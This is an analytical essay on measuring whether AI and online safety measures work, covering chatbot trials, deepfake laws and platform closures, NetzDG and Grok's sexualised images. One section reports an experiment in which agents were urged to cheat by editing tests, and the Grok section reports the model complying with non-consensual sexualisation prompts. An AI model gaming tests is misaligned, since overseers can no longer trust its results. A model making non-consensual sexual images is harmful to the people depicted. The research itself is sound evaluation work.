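Loneliness fell a little across the trial as a whole, but every participant used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group without one. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the fall. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) included such a group by assigning some people to Replika, a companion chatbot, and others to an activity without AI.

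None of these trials tested a safety measure, but a developer could use the same design to test one. For example, it could remind half of its users to take a break after an hour, then send both halves the same questionnaires a month later.

### Varying the safety measure

In 2021, Twitter ran a randomised trial of a message shown to users who were about to post a reply that its software scored as offensive. The message invited them to edit the reply, delete it or send it anyway. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) describes the six-week trial, which included 219,052 users. Twitter randomly assigned each user to see these messages or not when the user first wrote a reply that scored as offensive, so the trial included only people whom the measure could affect.

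Users who saw the messages sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies each, 6.4% fewer than the 6.20 in the control group. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard error, is about 4% to 9%. The total number of replies did not change significantly, so the messages did not seem to stop people from replying.

Users changed or cancelled 31% of the replies that triggered a message, far more than the measured effect of 6.4%. One reason for the gap is that the messages reached only some of the offensive replies. Users in the control arm sent about six offensive replies each, of which only about two would have triggered a message, partly because Twitter showed nobody more than two messages a day. Some users will also have edited one offensive reply into another. Reporting 31% as the measure's effect would have overstated that effect almost fivefold.

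Users in the trial were also most likely to edit or cancel their reply the first time they saw the message, and more likely to ignore it each time after that. A one-week trial would have covered mostly first encounters and missed much of this decline.

The weakest part of the experiment is its outcome measure. The software that triggered the message also counted the offensive replies, so a user who replaced an insult with a subtler one that the software missed would count as an improvement. In an earlier check by Katsaros and colleagues, human raters agreed with the software on 95% of a sample of flagged replies, but they did not report the same check on the edited replies, where this evasion would appear. They also report that the replies which had triggered a message drew fewer offensive answers from other people. This is closer to a reduction in harm, because it concerns what other users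 wrote.

Some researchers test chatbot safeguards on simulated people instead. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) ran each conversation between a simulated teenager and a chatbot twice, once with an instruction telling the chatbot to take account of a teenager's needs and once without. The researchers judged the replies against 22 criteria, such as whether the chatbot checked for immediate danger. Such a test puts nobody at risk, and the same simulated teenager can appear in both arms, which is impossible with real people. But like the audits in which researchers posed as teenagers, the test measures only what the chatbot writes.

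### Checks inside an agent's run

Companies increasingly let AI agents act on their own, for example to cancel customers' orders. Having a person or a second model review every action first is slow and expensive. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find out which reviews improve the outcome.

Each time the agent proposes an action, a virtual coin toss determines whether a reviewer looks at it or it goes ahead directly. A single run may include a dozen tosses. When the task ends, the researchers record whether the agent succeeded. Suppose the agent proposes 400 cancellations. If 150 of the 200 reviewed cancellations occur in successful runs, compared with 130 of the 200 unreviewed ones, reviewing a cancellation raises the success rate by about ten percentage points.

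That number depends on what happens afterwards. Let H be everything recorded up to the decision, Y the final outcome, and π the rule for later reviews. The effect of a review at a point with history h is

b(h; π) = E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | H = h]

where 1 means that the reviewer looks at this action and 0 that it goes ahead. Sawarni and colleagues estimate this effect in two ways, once with later reviews still decided by coin toss and once with no later reviews at all. If a review two steps later would catch the same mistake, a review now adds little in the first case but may save the run in the second. They also estimate the gain from a whole policy, such as reviewing every cancellation and nothing else, compared with never reviewing anything. They can't get that gain by adding up the effects of single reviews, because each review changes what the agent does next.

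Random assignment and a few standard assumptions are enough to estimate the first of these quantities. The other two are harder to estimate because few runs follow a given policy from start to finish. In a run with ten coin tosses, for example, the chance that none leads to a review is 1 in 1,024. The researchers therefore rely on a statistical model of how the effect depends on the history, and the accuracy of their estimates depends on the accuracy of that model.

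They checked the model on simulated customer service. From 2,280 runs with coin tosses, they estimated the gains from nine policies, and then ran each policy 456 times to estimate its gain directly. Both estimates were positive for all nine policies, and the direct estimate fell within the model's confidence interval for eight.

The value of a review varied widely between actions. In a simulated phone environment, reviewing all actions involving time and calculation raised the agent's score by 1.8 points, though the interval included zero (−0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing actions that converted a date into a computer's time format raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). A company with money for only a few reviews might start with these conversions.

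In a third setting, the researchers tested when an agent is most vulnerable to bad advice. After the agent failed an attempt at a programming task, a coin toss decided whether it received a neutral note or one urging it to cheat by editing the tests. The bad advice raised the rate of rule-breaking by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and by 9.4 points when only one attempt remained. The intervals for these two effects overlap, so the difference between them is suggestive at most.

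In the phone environment, Sawarni and colleagues reported results for 49 groups of actions without correcting for the number of comparisons. If reviews had no effect on any of them, two or three intervals would still exclude zero by chance. The researchers recommend confirming promising results in a separate trial. The agents were small models, and the two settings with reviews measured whether the agent did its job, not whether it avoided harm. A company could use the same design to measure harms such as data leaks or unauthorised payments, provided they happened often enough to measure.

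### How many users a trial needs

Statistical power is the probability that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5% of the time. Let p₁ be the share of users who suffer the harm without the measure and p₂ the share with it. The number of users needed in each arm is approximately

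n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The squared sum is about 7.85.

Suppose a measure reduces a harm by a fifth. If the harm affects 1 user in 100, then p₁ is 0.01 and p₂ is 0.008. The bracket equals 0.0178, the squared difference is 0.000004, and n is about 35,000. For the same proportional reduction, n increases steeply as the harm becomes rarer.

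| Users harmed without the measure | Users harmed with it | Users needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.8 in 10 | 3,200 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.8 in 100 | 35,000 |
| 1.5 in 1,000 | 1.2 in 1,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 in 10,000 | 3.5 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.8 in 100,000 | 35 million |

When a harm is rare, an experiment's ability to detect an effect depends on the number of cases. To detect a fall of a fifth, researchers need about 350 cases in the control arm, however many users that takes. To detect a fall of half, they need only 47, which would require 4.7 million users per arm if the harm occurred at a rate of 1 in 100,000.

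The middle row of the table uses OpenAI's finding that about 0.15% of its users in a given week showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, as reported in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. OpenAI could easily run a trial with 235,000 users per arm. The trial in the last row might also be feasible, since its two arms of 35 million would include about one in thirteen of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users (*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, 2026).

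Finding the cases would be much harder than enrolling the users. The same study examined 185 accounts of severe mental harm that people linked to chatbots, and it had to rely on volunteers' reports because no surveillance data existed. Nobody therefore knows p₁ for these harms. A company could use software to search conversations for signs of a crisis, but the software's mistakes would obscure the measure's effect. Suppose the harm affects 1 user in 100,000 and the measure prevents a fifth of cases. Suppose also that the software catches every case but raises a false alarm for 1 user in 10,000. The trial would then compare 11 flagged users per 100,000 with 10.8, and the formula gives about 430 million users per arm.

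A wrong guess about p₁ can leave even a much smaller trial underpowered. Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of the novices would finish the core tasks with the internet and 40.4% with language models, a gap that about 75 people per arm were enough to detect. The actual rates were around 6%, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They would have needed about 2,500 people per arm, each spending eight weeks in a laboratory, to detect the 1.32-fold rise they later estimated with the usual 80% power.

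Researchers need fewer people when the outcome is a score that every participant has. Loneliness in the ChatGPT trial had a standard deviation of 0.77 on a four-point scale. A trial could detect a difference of 0.1 points with about 930 people per arm, or fewer if it also accounted for each person's starting score. The smaller sample needed is one reason psychological trials measure loneliness instead of suicide attempts, but it also means they provide little evidence about suicide attempts.

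### Withholding protection

If a safety measure works, people in the control group suffer harm that the developer could have prevented. HM Treasury accepts a trial only if withholding the measure causes no undue ethical risk.

The usual defence of a control arm is that nobody yet knows whether the measure helps. Doctors gave heart patients flecainide to protect them, but patients on placebo turned out to be safer. Chatbot safeguards can also backfire. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) points to evidence that abrupt refusals and over-strict safety behaviour can distress users. For example, a lonely person who mentions self-harm and gets a stock message may feel cut off.

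This defence is strong for a new and untested measure, but weaker for one that most experts already consider helpful. Few parents would agree to a trial that hid crisis hotlines from suicidal teenagers, even if there is little evidence that chatbots' hotline messages save lives. Researchers can instead give both groups some protection by comparing two versions of the message, but this measures only the difference between the versions and requires more users. If harm is only 5% lower with the new version than with the old one, the trial needs about 17 times as many people as it would to detect a 20% reduction.

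Researchers can also limit the harm by checking results at planned intervals and stopping early if one arm is clearly worse off, as the heart investigators did. They need stricter thresholds for these early checks, because researchers who test for significance every week will eventually find it by chance.

Trials also differ in who decides whether they are ethical. An outside ethics board approved the laboratory trial, whose participants gave written consent. Twitter's own privacy, policy, legal and research departments reviewed its experiment. The company had good reason to consider the risk low, because the control group used Twitter as it was. The same internal review would be harder to defend for a trial about self-harm.

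For the worst harms, researchers can't run a realistic trial, because no ethics board would approve a test of whether a language model helps people build a weapon. They have to use harmless tasks that need similar skills. Before anyone relies on such a task, Vaccaro and colleagues want evidence that performance on it predicts performance on related harmless tasks. That evidence helps, but researchers still have to assume that results carry over from the most similar harmless task to the dangerous one.

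### When the arms affect each other

A trial also relies on the assumption that what happens in one arm does not affect the other. Researchers can come close to enforcing this in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the internet arm's computers, and only four of its 76 members reported occasionally using AI anyway. Excluding those four did not change the conclusions.

A company can't fully control which arm its users end up in, because someone who meets a filter can open a second account and may land in the control arm. If a fifth of the protected users got round the measure in this way, a true reduction of 20% would look like 16%. At a harm rate of 1 in 100,000, the trial would then need 56 million users per arm to detect the effect, up from 35 million. Researchers should still count these users in the arm they were first assigned to. Dropping those who switched would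 remove the most determined users from one arm only, which would make the filter look more effective than it is.

Effects can also spread between people who never change arms. On Twitter, users in one arm talked to users in the other. If the messages made some users more polite, the control users they argued with may have become more polite too. The two arms would then look more alike, and the trial would underestimate the effect of showing the messages to everyone.

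Spillover can also exaggerate an effect. Suppose an image website gives half of its users a filter against fake nudes, and that without the filter each half would make 100 such pictures a month. The filtered half now makes 20, but some of its members ask friends in the unfiltered half for pictures, so that half makes 130. Comparing the two halves would give an estimated reduction of 110 pictures a month, although the total has fallen by only 50, from 200 to 150.

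Researchers can reduce spillover by randomising whole groups, such as schools or cities, since people exchange pictures mostly with others nearby. This requires a larger sample, because members of a group resemble each other. If each group has m members and the correlation between members is r, the trial needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many people as one that randomises individuals. With schools of 1,000 pupils and a correlation of only 0.01, it needs about 11 times as many.

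The victims of fake nudes are usually not the website's users, and randomising schools also helps with this harder problem. A company that randomised individual users could survey both arms without reaching any of the women in the pictures. To compare harm between the arms, it would have to trace pictures back to the accounts that made them, which it could do only for pictures that somebody found and reported. If the pupils who make these pictures mostly target their own classmates, researchers who randomise schools can instead ask all the pupils whether anyone has made such a picture of them. The researchers would then also count pictures made with other tools, including those made by pupils who switched after the filter refused their requests.

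## Natural experiments with laws and platform closures

A company can give a filter to only some schools, but a national law or a website closure affects everyone in the country or on the site at once. Evaluators then have to find a comparison group that the event happened not to affect. Researchers call this kind of quasi-experiment a natural experiment because nobody arranged it for the comparison.

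### Difference-in-differences

Suppose that one country bans fake nude images in January and its neighbour does not. Reports to helplines rise from 100 to 120 a month in the country with the ban, and from 60 to 95 in the neighbour. The difference-in-differences estimate of the ban's effect is

(120 − 100) − (95 − 60) = −15

The first bracket contains the effect of the ban plus the effect of everything else that changed, such as better image generators. The second contains only the effect of those other changes. Subtracting the second from the first removes the changes the two countries share, and the countries don't need to start at the same level.

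The estimate is right only if reports would have risen by the same amount in both countries without the ban. Nobody can observe that, so evaluators check whether the two series moved in parallel before the ban. They also have to decide whether to assume the same absolute rise or the same percentage rise. If better generators raise reports by the same percentage everywhere, the first country would have matched its neighbour's 58% rise and reached 158 without the ban, and the estimated effect is −38 instead of −15.

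### Synthetic control

Comparing a country with a single neighbour is reliable only if the two are well matched, and an evaluator who can pick from twenty countries could pick the one that gives the result she wants. In 2003 the economists Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal published a method, now known as synthetic control, that selects the comparison by calculation.

The evaluator starts with a donor pool, a set of units that the event did not affect but that otherwise resemble the treated one. If the treated unit is one section of a web forum, the donors could be the forum's other sections. She then looks for a weighted average of the donors that behaves like the treated section. Let Y₁ₜ be the number of posts in the treated section in week t, Yⱼₜ the number in donor j, and wⱼ that donor's weight. The gap in week t is

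Gₜ = Y₁ₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. A computer finds the weights that minimize the sum of the squared gaps before the event. In an invented example with two donors, equal weights reproduce the treated section exactly, although neither donor matches it alone.

| Posts | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 (after the event) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated section | 100 | 110 | 130 | 170 |
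| Donor P | 80 | 90 | 120 | 130 |
| Donor Q | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
| Half P, half Q | 100 | 110 | 130 | 140 |
| Gap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The mix stands in for the counterfactual, so the estimated effect in week 4 is 30 extra posts. A mix that has tracked the section through months of holidays and fashions probably responds to the same influences. A good fit is weaker evidence of this when there are many donors and few weeks, because the computer can then find a matching mix by luck. If no mix fits, the evaluator should discard the comparison. This happens, for example, when the section is busier than every donor, because a weighted average of the donors cannot exceed the busiest one.

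Even with a perfect fit, a gap of 30 might be nothing unusual. To find out, the evaluator runs a placebo test. She pretends that the event happened to donor P, builds a synthetic control for P from the other sections, and repeats this for every donor. For each one she calculates

R = (average of Gₜ² after the event) / (average of Gₜ² before it)

Dividing by the earlier error keeps a donor from getting a large R just because it was badly fitted. The p-value is the treated section's rank by R, divided by the number of sections ranked. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 0.05 with 20 sections and 0.10 with ten, however large the treated section's gap. Because the gaps are squared, R is the same for a fall as for a rise of the same size.

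The donors must also be free of the event's effects, because spillover distorts this comparison just as it distorts a randomised trial.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the end of MrDeepfakes

On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump had already indicated he would sign. According to Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026), it is the first federal statute to criminalise publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images. A week after the vote, MrDeepfakes, the best-known website for fake sexual videos of celebrities, shut down. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) had counted almost 43,000 videos there in November 2023, with more than 1.5 billion views in total.

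Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the vote and the closure as one event and estimated its effect on three other websites. They withheld the names of two to avoid sending them visitors. Website A is a large forum with a section for fakes, which may depict only adults with some degree of fame under the forum's rules. Website B is an image site where users tag their own uploads. The third is 4chan, an anonymous message board with a section where people request sexual images. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts from that section, 86.1% asked for a fake sexual image of someone, often a girlfriend, wife, colleague or classmate.

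The donors were the other pornographic sections of the same website. The data cover November 2024 to September 2025, about 25 weeks before the House vote and 23 after. A "new" contributor is someone who had not posted for two months.

| Section | Outcome | Average weekly gap after the vote | Rank in placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, fakes | Posts | +737.1 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
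| Website A, fakes | New contributors | +111.2 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +102.7 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11.1 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17.0 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −64.8 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, requests | Posts | +3,294.2 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The gaps are large for Website A (roughly half of the section's average weekly posts over the study) and 4chan (roughly a third), and smaller for AI-generated posts on Website B (about a tenth). Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the event moved activity to other websites rather than suppressing it. They count the 4chan result as significant because 0.100 is the lowest p-value possible with ten boards. But having so few boards doesn't make the evidence stronger, because the 4chan board would still rank first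 by chance one time in ten.

Still, a section full of AI content ranked first on all three websites, which would rarely happen by chance. Something probably did set AI-made sexual images apart from other pornography in 2025, but it is much less clear that the vote and the closure caused the difference.

### Other reasons for the rise

Posts on Website A began to diverge from the synthetic control in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepfakes closed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro therefore repeated the analysis with an earlier date, 16 March, the British deadline for websites to assess their risk of hosting illegal content. The average gap hardly changed (763 posts a week), but the ratio R rose from 79 to 635, so most of the rise must come from a better fit before the cutoff date. In the first analysis, they had fitted the control partly to weeks in which the section was already diverging.

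They take the check as evidence that the result is robust. I think it counts against the closure as the main cause, because a closure can't drive users elsewhere before it happens. Some users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest. A popular new image generator in March would have had the same effect on the data.

Improvement in AI generators is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. The donor sections hold mostly ordinary pornography, so they correct for holidays and for a website's general growth but not for progress in AI. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 downloadable models for making fakes of particular people, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. With growth like that, the AI section might rank first in a placebo test around almost any date.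 Researchers could check by pretending that the event took place in, for example, January. If the gap appeared then too, it would reflect a trend.

Researchers could also use AI images of invented people as the comparison, since these benefit from the same generators but the Act doesn't cover them. Website B's tags roughly allow this. Its "AI-generated" tag covers anything made with AI, whether or not the person exists, while "Fakes" is for images altered to look like someone else. AI-generated posts rose and posts tagged as fakes stayed on trend, as one would expect if generators had improved and the event had done little. But the tags are unreliable, because users choose them without much guidance, and some may have switched from "Celebrities" or "Fakes" to the less incriminating "AI-generated" once the law was coming.

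An unrelated incident took all of 4chan down from 14 to 25 April, and the House voted three days after the site came back. The donor boards were down as well, so the outage cancels out if every board recovered at the same pace, but not if people with unanswered requests returned sooner than people who only browse. The requests section was below its control before the outage and above it afterwards, and posting on both returned to its earlier trend only around 19 May. A brief backlog could hardly have lasted until September, but the outage makes the starting date on 4chan almost impossible to interpret.

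The gap on each website is therefore a sum:

gap = posts displaced from MrDeepfakes + extra posts due to better generators − posts deterred by the law

A positive gap rules out deterrence only if nothing else was pushing posts up. Suppose that on Website A, better generators added 1,000 posts a week, former users of MrDeepfakes added 100, and fear of prosecution reduced posts by 363. The gap would be 737, as observed, even though the law had deterred a good deal of abuse.

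### How much MrDeepfakes could have displaced

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro report 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, or about 134 a week over seven years. That is less than a fifth of the weekly gain on Website A alone, so at first sight displacement can't explain the rise.

But the average is misleading, because Han and colleagues found that the site had little activity in its first years and grew rapidly from 2021. In the extreme case where all 43,000 videos they counted appeared after the start of 2021 and uploads grew steadily from zero, the site would have been adding about 580 videos a week by November 2023 and, if growth continued, nearly 900 by the time it closed. Displacement could then account for the whole gain on Website A from May onwards. Former users may also have reposted videos they had saved. A few hundred reposts a week would add up to less than half of the old collection by September.

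Counting people gives a somewhat firmer answer. Website A gained 111 more new contributors a week than its control, or about 2,560 over 23 weeks. By November 2023, only 1,880 users had ever uploaded a video to MrDeepfakes, and 657 of them had posted 95% of the videos. The 2,560 includes some people twice, because anyone who returns after a two-month break counts as new. Even so, uploaders could explain the increase only if nearly all of them moved to Website A. The alternative is that some of MrDeepfakes' roughly 600,000 registered members, most of whom had only watched videos, began to post.

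Displacement poorly explains the gap on 4chan, which adds up to about 76,000 posts in 23 weeks. The whole MrDeepfakes forum held 43,350 posts when Han and colleagues collected them, including 1,241 public requests for videos. The two communities also differed in whom they made requests about. MrDeepfakes banned requests for people who weren't famous, though its moderators enforced the rule badly, while 4chan's users mostly asked for pictures of people they knew.

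So displacement may account for much of the later rise on Website A but little of the rise on 4chan. This finding is weaker than a claim that the activity moved, but it doesn't support the claim that the closure reduced new posts overall either. To estimate the total effect, researchers would need to know how much MrDeepfakes would have added after May 2025, which nobody can observe.

The study counts new posts, so it also leaves out a possible benefit of the closure, which removed tens of thousands of old videos that were still drawing viewers. It matters to an actress in one of them whether a video with 14,000 views (the median on the site) has disappeared or survives somewhere with 200. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro regard their counts as a lower bound on total engagement, but they didn't measure viewing, which could have fallen while posting rose.

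### A law on the day of its passage

The Act has two main parts, criminal penalties for people who publish the images and a duty on platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The penalties took effect when the president signed the Act in May 2025, but platforms had until May 2026 to set up a removal procedure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign of removals on any of the three websites, but this is not evidence that the duty fails, because their data end about eight months before it began.

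Enforcement against websites also came later. In June 2026, federal agencies seized the domain names of two websites with hundreds of thousands of fake images and videos, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey announced in *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. TechSpot reported that prosecutors described this as the first domain seizure under the Act. The 2025 study tests whether news of a law frightened people, but an evaluation of the law in force would have to start from these later dates.

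The removal duty may work differently on the three websites. Website A seems to ignore removal requests and runs on infrastructure linked to Belize. Website B appears to honour them. On 4chan, posts vanish within days, often before anyone could process a complaint, but other users may have saved the picture by then.

The law may have had nothing to do with the closure. According to the notice on MrDeepfakes, which 404 Media quoted in *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, a service provider had permanently withdrawn and data had been lost. Bellingcat (2025), a group of investigative journalists, thought the closure was related to its own inquiry, because the site closed soon after reporters had approached a man they identified as a major figure behind it. If Bellingcat is right, the site might have closed that week whatever the law was, and its closure is not evidence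 of what legislation can achieve.

### Whether small obstacles still help

Kamachee and colleagues argued that small obstacles reduce abuse because many perpetrators are teenagers with little skill or patience. Closing one website created hardly any obstacle, since people could search for others with the same material, often free. The rise on three other websites after the closure therefore doesn't necessarily contradict their argument.

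The two claims also concern different people. Someone who uploads videos to a specialist forum has already overcome the obstacles that might stop a fourteen-year-old with a classmate's photograph. If the closure discouraged such boys from starting, that would not reduce the number of posts on Website A, because they had never posted there.

The 4chan result is harder to reconcile with the friction argument. People who ask strangers to undress a colleague in a photo need no software or skill, only the board's address, and their requests rose. As long as volunteers do the work for free, making the tools harder to use will stop fewer unskilled people than Kamachee and colleagues hope. I don't think the findings conflict, but the study suggests that an obstacle won't change much unless it also covers the easy alternatives.

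### FOSTA-SESTA and the return of the advertisements

Posts are still a proxy for injuries. Researchers who studied FOSTA-SESTA, a 2018 American law against sex trafficking, were able to measure outcomes closer to the harm itself. An early draft of *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, by Zeng, Smith and Danaher, describes a similar sequence of events, in which two of the largest platforms for sex advertisements closed within two weeks of the Senate's vote. Craigslist removed its personal ads on 23 March, and the Department of Justice seized Backpage on 6 April.

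In the published version, Zeng, Danaher and Smith (2022) examined prostitution arrests and violence against women as well as the advertisements. The number of ads fell and then recovered, but the ads were spread over more websites. *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One* (2022), a summary on the legal scholar Eric Goldman's blog, reports that the market had moved mainly to offshore sites that could still reach American customers. According to Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro's summary, the law and the closures had no apparent effect on arrests or violence.

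An evaluator who stopped counting advertisements in April 2018 would have reported a success. The later figures are better evidence of displacement than those for MrDeepfakes, because the ads disappeared and then came back elsewhere, whereas there was no initial drop in deepfakes.

Both outcomes are imperfect measures of harm. Arrests depend on how hard the police look, and they might fall because officers lost a convenient list of advertisements. Violence against women is the outcome the law's supporters would most want to reduce, but only part of it is connected to commercial sex, so a real benefit for the women in the ads might be too small to detect in the total.

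### NetzDG and attacks on refugees

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) is a more encouraging precedent. It became law in October 2017, and from January 2018 social media companies with more than two million German users risked fines of up to €50 million if they failed to remove hateful posts within 24 hours of a report. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) examines whether the law reduced physical attacks on refugees.

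They used difference-in-differences, but with degrees of exposure instead of a treated and an untreated group. If online hate leads to attacks, the law should have reduced attacks most in places where the most people had been reading hateful posts. The researchers measured exposure by the number of local Facebook followers of the AfD, a far-right party whose page was a centre of anti-refugee content. They followed 4,466 municipalities from 2016 to 2019, a period with 10,080 recorded incidents, mostly damage to refugees' homes but also 1,693 assaults.

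After the law, municipalities with one standard deviation more AfD followers per inhabitant had about 1% fewer incidents than they would otherwise have had. In the seven quarters before the law, incidents had followed similar trends in municipalities with many followers and those with few.

The 1% figure is imprecise. The researchers transformed the incident counts with a function that resembles a logarithm but can handle zeros, and read the result as a percentage. That reading is unreliable near zero, and most municipalities had no incidents in most quarters. The estimated drop in their preferred analysis is 0.009 on a scale where the average before the law was 0.12, or about 7% of the average. The drop is also statistically significant when the analysis uses plain counts.

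The refugee crisis was subsiding at the time and a federal election had just ended, so attacks might have fallen most in far-right areas even without the law. The researchers included the AfD's vote share in their analysis and found that places with more AfD voters saw relatively more attacks after the law. A rival explanation would have to account for attacks falling where the party had many Facebook followers but not where it had many voters, and it is hard to imagine how the election or a fall in arrivals could produce that pattern.

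This comparison can't give a national total. If the law had prevented one attack in every municipality, regardless of exposure, the estimate would be zero. To estimate the total, Jiménez Durán and colleagues built a synthetic Germany out of 21 other countries, because trends in hate crime differed too much between countries for difference-in-differences. Germany had about 0.03 fewer hate crimes per 10,000 inhabitants than its synthetic counterpart, or some 250 fewer a year. I have less confidence in this figure than in the local comparison, because the data are yearly and begin in 2009, which leaves fewer than ten points before the law to match using 21 countries. Hate crime had also risen sharply when more than a million refugees arrived in 2015 and 2016, and part of that rise would probably have reversed without the law.

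The researchers also looked for the mechanism. Tweets about refugees by the most toxic quarter of users became 19% less toxic relative to other users' tweets. The law's effect was twice as large on attacks with several perpetrators as on attacks with one, which suggests that it made organising harder, though the number of attackers was known for only 9% of incidents. Surveys showed no improvement in attitudes towards refugees. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, describe the law as disrupting the channels that turn hatred into violence.

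Use of the moderated platforms rose by 8% relative to Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia, compared with the same platforms in other countries. That answers the worry that moderation drives ordinary users away, but it doesn't show whether hateful users moved to smaller apps without moderators, which the researchers did not track. The main result already includes the effect of such moves, because an attack on a refugee shelter is counted whichever app the attackers used. Counts of posts on selected websites can miss people who move elsewhere.

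NetzDG also had easier targets than the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Facebook and Twitter could pay fines and risked losing German users, whereas Website A has no obvious owner for an American court to summon. A closer parallel to the German study would measure the Act's effect on the large social networks where pupils share pictures. To use the German researchers' method, evaluators would need a record of victims by place and date that began before the law, like the one a foundation and a refugee charity had been keeping in Germany.

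## Before-and-after counts and incident reports

Evaluators of most AI safety measures have a count from before the measure, perhaps one from after it, and whatever journalists, hotlines and developers happened to report. They have no record comparable to the German one of attacks on refugees. The restrictions on the chatbot Grok in January 2026 are a useful case because an unusual number of people kept counts.

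### Fourteen times as many images

Grok's developer, xAI, also owns the social network X. Users there could reply to someone's photograph with a request for Grok to edit it, and Grok's account posted the result publicly. On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and requests rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported that Grok had posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk shared the picture and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

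Those totals include harmless pictures. To estimate how many were sexualised, the Center for Countering Digital Hate took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. According to its table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an AI-assisted analysis classed 12,995 of them (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million, and 101 as sexualised images of likely children, which scales up to 23,338.

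The sample is large, so chance error in the first estimate is only about 30,000 images either way. The estimate for children is less precise because each image in the sample represents 231 on X. Its 95% interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000 images.

The definition of a sexualized image affects the count much more than the sampling does. The centre counted images of anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women, used two AI models on 525,000 images, and reached a deliberately cautious estimate of 1.8 million. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) noted that the centre did not say how many images were made without consent. The centre's 3 million would include a swimwear model who asked Grok to edit her own photograph and might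 leave out a Muslim woman whose headscarf Grok removed against her will.

### What changed on X

On 9 January (8 January in some accounts), X limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that it had "implemented technological measures" to stop users from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026). This block also applied to paying users.

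The first step of the mechanism, restricting users without a subscription, is well documented. EUobserver found on 9 January that these users were prompted to buy one, at €9.39 for a month. Paying users were still making sexualised deepfakes in public, though there seemed to be fewer. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by a European non-profit, reported that verified users had accounted for 22% of generations before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If those users had carried on as before and nobody else had subscribed, the number of images would have fallen by 78%.

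AI Forensics also measured what share of the images depicted people in minimal attire. It was 53% in a sample of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January, and below 10% by 13–14 January. If the total number of images also fell by 78%, there would be about 96% fewer such images, but the 78% is an assumption, and nobody outside the company seems to have published the real figure.

The dates also make the fall in the share hard to attribute, because it had already happened less than a day after X announced the block. The announcement's wording allows that X's engineers may have switched the block on earlier, or the people willing to pay may have been asking for other things. Users also had reasons to be afraid by then. French authorities had opened an investigation on 2 January, Musk had threatened people who made illegal content on the 3rd, and Britain's regulator, Ofcom, had begun an investigation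 on the 12th, the day Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok.

The technical block worked on many of the requests it targeted. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account afterwards largely ignored requests for bikinis, though it still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. But the block did not remove existing pictures. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reported that 29 of the 101 images of children in the sample were still public on 15 January. Scaled up as before, that is about 6,700 pictures.

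### The retests

Nine Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and each other fully clothed and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 prompts (82%) on 14–16 January and 29 of 43 (67%) on 27–28 January. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama were given the same or nearly the same prompts and refused them all, so a developer could evidently have blocked them.

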